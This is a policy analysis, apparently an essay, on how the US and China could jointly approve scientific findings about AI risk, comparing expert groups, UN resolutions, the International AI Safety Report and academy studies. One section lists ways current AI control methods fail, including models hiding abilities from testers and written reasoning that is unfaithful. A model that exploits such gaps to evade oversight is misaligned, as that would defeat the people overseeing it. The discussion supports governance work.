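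The American Meteorological Society criticised the Energy Department's report for picking data to support its findings, and the society's associate executive director said that scientists have to consider all the evidence. Judith Curry, who co-wrote the report, rejected the criticism, arguing that policymakers need to know when analysts reach different conclusions and that enforcing consensus had hidden this. Each has a point, but disagreement is useful to a reader only when both sides have looked at all the evidence and can say where they began to disagree.

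In the invented example, a second academy that rejected the finding would lower the reader's estimate from 73% to 43%, slightly below where it started. Readers would therefore learn almost nothing about AI from the split verdict alone, but they could learn a good deal from the reasons for it. If the American committee relied on laboratory tests that the Chinese committee thought unrealistic, researchers could run better tests. If the Chinese committee had left out Chinese models, readers would know which gap to ask about. The joint note should have to explain every disagreement in terms that each academy accepts as a fair account of its own view.

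Two reports with matching findings would have more standing with scientists in both countries than a text negotiated between officials. They would have less standing elsewhere, because a ministry in Brasília or Jakarta would have no more part in the studies than in a bilateral expert group. The academies could reduce this problem by including reviewers from other countries, as the American side's principles already encourage.

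The academies could publish together only when the slower one had finished. If the two sides spent the first three months of 2027 on the protocol and three months after the studies on the note and signatures, the note would be signed in about August 2027 if the studies were as fast as the climate one. With studies of the usual length, it would be signed between January 2028 and January 2029, when Trump leaves office.

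The hardest obstacle is that Washington distrusts the American academy, while Beijing controls the Chinese one. An administration that is threatening to debar the academies is unlikely to sign a note based on their work, whatever it contains. The White House could more easily approve a panel of its own choosing, like Wright's, but scientists would have little reason to believe it. CAISI would be a better substitute, although relying on a government office would make the American arrangement more like the Chinese one.

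If neither government would sign, the academies could still write the reports and publish the note under the names of the academies' presidents, as they did with the climate statement in 2005. That would not be a jointly approved assessment in the sense used here, but it would give a later administration, or the expert group under the Super Intelligence Dialogue if the governments ever appointed one, a list of findings that both countries' scientists had already accepted.

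## One finding followed through the four routes

One sentence in the UN panel's July report would belong on any such list: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It favours neither country and is already available in Chinese. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) repeats it word for word among the panel's warnings. Neither government has had to vote on it, so the objections, compromise wordings and dates that follow are estimates, each based on a precedent.

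### What the sentence rests on

A negotiator who disliked the sentence would start with its weak references. The executive summary of the published UN report has no references. The governance section's milder version, that such methods "remain underdeveloped", cites only a 2015 paper from MIRI, the campaigning institute, on designing systems that let people correct them or shut them down. An American official looking for a reason to refuse would quickly find this weakness.

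A claim that something is lacking is hard to support with a reference anyway, because no single experiment can show that a method doesn't exist. The drafters would do better to list the methods people use now and state how each can fail. The panel has most of the material elsewhere in its report:

- Testing before release can miss abilities that a model hides.
- Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers helps only if that reasoning is faithful to what the model is doing.
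- A detector trained on a model's internal activity might reveal dishonesty, but outsiders can't build one for a closed model without deeper access than evaluators now have.
- Monitoring after release works poorly for open models, because anyone can run a copy that the developer never sees.

A delegate could argue for days about "lacking" but would struggle to dispute all four of these points.

### Four versions of one sentence

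In a bilateral expert group, about six specialists from each country would write the sentence, and either government could block it. Washington would probably object to the implication that American companies are selling agents they cannot control. Beijing would probably want a clause about benefits, since the agreed subject of the dialogue is "risks and benefits". Getting loss of control onto the agenda may be harder than overcoming either objection, because the Asia Society expects it to feature only in its most optimistic scenario.

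The finding would probably survive as "Present methods may fail to keep AI agents under human control when they work for long periods without supervision." This is step 3 of the earlier example, with a description replacing "highly autonomous". The 1958 experts did better by stating what their network would miss, and an AI group could do the same if its members agreed on a test.

At the UN, diplomats would negotiate a General Assembly resolution around the panel's sentence. The panel's members would not take part, and each has promised not to accept instructions from any government. Washington would object to the venue and could cite the panel's staffing as a new reason. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, although member states had not wanted to give it that job, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Beijing might point out that three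 of the panel's four listed donors, Germany, Japan and Spain, are American allies. But it would probably put more effort into adding paragraphs about helping developing countries.

Two versions could pass. One begins "Recognizes that reliable methods remain underdeveloped" and would probably pass despite American opposition, as the list of panel members did in February. The other begins "Notes the panel's finding" and might pass without a vote, as the two AI resolutions of 2024 did, but it would not count as approval.

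For the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's writers would draft the sentence for a joint summary. Thirty governments could comment on it, and the United States and China would both have to accept it. A Chinese delegate could object that many of the report's authors work at American universities and hardly any work in China. An American delegate, if the United States sent one, could cite the second edition's judgement that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, and ask for that judgement to come first.

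The authors could agree to that, because it is true. The finding might then read, "Current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control for good, but nobody has yet shown a method that would reliably control more autonomous ones." This version is longer than the original but loses little of its meaning. The climate panel kept its carbon budget in much the same way, by nearly doubling the length of the text.

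The academies would produce the strongest text. In a joint note, they might say that both judge it at least likely that no current method reliably controls highly autonomous agents. The American academies avoid questions with too little evidence, so their committee would probably limit the finding to agents that people can already test. Beijing would have little reason to object, since Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has publicly said harsher things. The White House would object to who wrote the note, whatever it contained. The academies' 2005 climate statement is a precedent for frankness, but no government had to sign it.

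### When each version could appear

These dates assume that work begins in mid-December 2026 and that nothing goes wrong.

| Route | Estimated steps | Earliest approved text | Precedent for the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | New edition in February, then six weeks for comments, redrafting and a session | March 2027 | The report's yearly cycle and the climate panel's approval sessions |
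| Bilateral expert group | Four months to a first meeting, seven weeks of writing, eight weeks for officials to comment | August 2027 | The gap between the Beijing summit and the first AI exchange, the 1958 conference, the climate panel's comment round |
| Paired academy studies | A few weeks to find money and authors, three months on the protocol, six weeks of study, three months for the note and signatures | August 2027 | The American academies' 2025 climate study |
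| UN resolution on the July 2026 report | Eleven months of negotiation | November 2027 | The negotiation of the panel's terms |

The March date is the least realistic because the United States would first have to rejoin the advisory panel. March 2028 is a better guess. The November date is more plausible, but the text passed then would probably lack American support. The August date for a bilateral group depends on Trump and Xi appointing it, and the August date for the academies depends on finding an American official who will sign a note based on their work.

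A text's date also doesn't show how much evidence the text contains. An expert group that wrote for seven weeks would mostly choose among studies its members already knew.

### The four venues against the four tests

| Venue | Legitimacy | Speed | Willingness of both governments | Watering down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral expert group | Strong in two capitals, weak elsewhere, because no other state takes part | Months if leaders appoint it soon, one to two years if new institutions come first | Most plausible, because both already talk about AI, though neither has proposed a group | Serious risk, because officials could weaken a text in private |
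| UN panel and a resolution | Widest, because every member state can vote | Slow, because diplomacy takes about a year after the panel writes | Beijing backs the panel, but Washington voted against it | Little in the panel's own text, much more in a resolution |
| International AI Safety Report with an approval step | Good among scientists, weaker in Beijing while few authors work in China | Fastest on paper, because the yearly edition already exists | China takes part, but the United States has left and the chair dislikes negotiation | Limited if authors can refuse a wording, though they may soften drafts beforehand |
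| Paired academy studies | Strong among scientists in both countries, weaker elsewhere | Fast only if both academies match the 2025 climate study | Beijing can direct its academy, but Washington is threatening its own | Least, because governments can accept or refuse a sentence but cannot rewrite it |

If either government refuses, the attempt ends, whereas a slow route still produces a text eventually and a text with narrow legitimacy may gain readers later. The bilateral group ranks first on willingness, but that should not settle the choice, because American willingness can change quickly, as it did over the International AI Safety Report.

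### How the purpose changes the ranking

If officials mainly want a shared vocabulary, it hardly matters that the finding is watered down, as long as both sides know what "control" means in it. The bilateral group ranks first, because its members would draft in both languages and could bring the definitions straight into the next round of talks. The academies come second. They have the nuclear glossary as a model, but they would have to persuade officials to adopt their terms. The safety report comes third, since Chinese scholars already borrow its categories, and the UN panel comes last, because its sentence leaves "highly autonomous" undefined.

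The best way to persuade sceptics at home differs between the two capitals. Beijing has used its engineering academy's advice in national AI policy, so a frank report from a Chinese academy might persuade officials there. In Washington, many sceptics also distrust the American academies, and a warning from them would mostly reach readers who already agreed. The same sentence signed by Bessent would carry more weight, because nobody would accuse the Trump administration of wanting to regulate AI. But sceptics could fairly object to the words "may fail", since almost anything may fail.

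A technical basis for a later agreement needs precise findings, regular revision and a test that both sides can run. The safety report would rank first if the United States returned to it, because it already has the chapters and a yearly cycle. Without the Americans, the paired academy studies would rank first, since two full reports would show exactly where the experts agreed and why they disagreed elsewhere. The bilateral expert group might see more evidence from companies, but secrecy could limit what its members shared. A US executive order in June set up a classified benchmark for advanced cyber abilities, so the American experts might know a threshold that they could not tell their Chinese colleagues. The UN panel again comes last, partly because it cannot cover military uses, which an agreement between the two countries might well include.

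All three purposes concern only Washington and Beijing. If the aim were to persuade Brazil or Indonesia to act on the finding, the UN panel would be the first choice.

### Academy studies that feed a bilateral group

The academies could write their reports first and pass them to a group under the Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would draft the joint note. This would remove the academies' main weakness, that no official has a clear duty to respond to them. It would also give the expert group a published text to start from, so anyone could see whether the group had changed "no present method reliably controls" to "may fail to control".

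The extra stage need not add much time, because the group's work would replace the three months the academies would spend on the note. If both studies finished in May 2027, as the climate study's pace would allow, the group could write for seven weeks and officials could comment for eight, which again gives a date in August. With studies of the usual length, the combination would take until 2028 or early 2029, about as long as the academies alone.

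Under this arrangement, Washington would still distrust its academy and Beijing would still control its own. CAISI could replace the American academy, with the advantage that five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI) have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. But in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluation reports while the government implemented the new executive order, according to the Asia Society. If CAISI could not publish its study, the public could not compare it with a joint note.

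### A bilateral group that adopts an existing chapter

A quicker way to combine routes would be for the expert group to take a chapter that independent scientists have already written and ask both governments to endorse it. The group would save about seven weeks of writing and could finish in June 2027. Fudan University's commentary describes the UN report as a template that others can extend and revise, which is roughly what the group would be doing.

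Washington and Beijing could borrow the climate panel's distinction between approving a summary and accepting the chapters. They could accept a chapter on AI agents and approve five or six sentences from it, so that neither would have to defend every paragraph.

This means the group doesn't have to draft from scratch, and it makes changes visible, but it still gives the original authors no veto. The group would also inherit the chapter's faults, including its reliance on a single reference for "underdeveloped", so it would have to add a page of evidence. A chapter from the International AI Safety Report would suit Washington better than one from the UN, although the United States has withdrawn from that report too.

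### The two tracks proposed in 2024

The most developed plan for combining reports predates both the UN panel and Trump's return to office. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) set out the conclusions of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They argued that no single body could meet every demand on an assessment. Including many countries gives an assessment political weight but slows it. A narrow focus on advanced AI would frustrate governments that care more about benefits, among them China and France. Relying only on peer-reviewed studies would exclude the newest evidence, much of which belongs to companies.

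They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one on a cycle of several years, with governments approving the summaries much as they do at the climate panel. A separate body would publish a narrower report on advanced AI, led by independent academics, at least once a year. Governments would have little say in that report beyond, for example, endorsing its list of questions.

The two would stay separate, but the UN could sign a memorandum formally requesting the yearly report as material for its own, and the bodies could share advisers or give each other observer seats. Pouget and colleagues warned against closer ties because the yearly report would lose its speed if it had to wait for the UN, and pressure to make the two sets of findings match would threaten its independence. They also warned the UN against relying on the yearly report alone, because some states would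 feel excluded and might reject the result.

States did almost the opposite at the UN, so the world now has two yearly reports led by scientists and none that governments approve. Pouget and colleagues had predicted that a scientist-led UN process might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The prediction about dilution seems fair, since control takes up a few lines in a report that also covers farming, schools and endangered languages. The prediction about legitimacy is less certain, because 117 states support the panel. The panel's sentence on control is also probably stronger than any those states would have negotiated.

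The scheme could still work on a smaller scale, with the bilateral group replacing the slow UN track. The International AI Safety Report would come out each February, and the group would then decide which of its findings both governments could sign. Speed and approval would no longer conflict, because the scientists would never wait for the diplomats. A full UN track that began in December 2026 and took three years, like a biodiversity assessment, would report at the end of 2029.

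An American expert could bring the February safety report to a meeting without Washington rejoining the report's advisory panel. Pouget and colleagues point to the Stern Review as a precedent. The British government commissioned this 2006 study of the economics of climate change, and it influenced the UN's work without any formal link because it was good and people read it.

The scaled-down scheme still has two weaknesses. The approved text would always be some months behind the science. Beijing might also feel excluded from a report written mostly by people at Western institutions, a reaction Pouget and colleagues feared at the UN. The group could reduce this by taking a Chinese study as a second source. Moving the report out of Britain might also help, though none of the three hosts that Pouget and colleagues considered is ideal. The network of national AI safety institutes had no Chinese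 member when they wrote. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, would struggle to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, is the most open of the three, but its funding often comes project by project.

They also suggested that trusted intermediaries could supply the missing company evidence by collecting test results from developers, removing confidential details and passing on the rest. CAISI's agreements with American companies are a start. China has no evaluator with clear authority to do the same, so at first the evidence would come mostly from the American side.

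### Safeguards and what they cost

Each safeguard against watering down has a price, usually a lower chance that the governments will take part at all.

An authors' veto would stop the sentence from being weakened to "Controlling AI agents may become harder in future." In the earlier model, both governments accept a wording that the scientists could sign 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, a process without a veto produces a signed sentence at step 1 or 2, while a process with a veto produces none. The veto therefore prevents bad sentences but doesn't make good ones more likely, unless a government wants a joint text badly enough to compromise. It suits the International AI Safety Report, whose chair already has the final say. It would be less effective in a bilateral group, because the governments would have chosen the authors who were supposed to resist them.

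Printed dissent does less damage, but governments can use it too. When Bengio's team published its interim report in 2024, Ireland's representative recorded a concern that the general tone was "excessively negative". The objection did no harm because the text did not change and readers could judge for themselves. A signed sentence about loss of control would be worth much less with a government's complaint printed beneath it. Scientists should therefore be free to dissent in print, as long as they identify the sentence and cite evidence, but a government should have to either accept a sentence or decline it.

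Publishing the draft before approval lets outsiders see every change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommended something similar for the UN, with working groups releasing reports as preliminary drafts once their own members had approved them. But a public draft can harden positions. A Chinese or American official who might have accepted "lacking" in private could find it harder to do so after a newspaper had called the sentence a defeat. A bilateral group could reasonably compromise by lodging the experts' draft with a third party, such as the Swiss government, which would release it on the day the approved text appeared, or after a fixed number of months if none did. Officials would know that their edits would become public, but they could still negotiate in private.

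Expiry dates would matter most for findings about particular systems. At the pace of progress that the UN panel cites, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow three- to eightfold in a year. A finding about "present methods" should therefore stand for no more than about twelve months without review. Definitions could last longer, perhaps five years, because officials need stable terms and a definition doesn't go out of date when a new model appears. The 1958 report had no expiry date, which was one of its faults.

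If a sentence lapses on a fixed date, a government that regretted signing it could wait for that date. The two sides could agree in advance to keep lapsed sentences on a public list, with the date each government signed. A government that declined to renew a sentence would then have to cite the evidence that had changed its mind or leave a blank beside its name.
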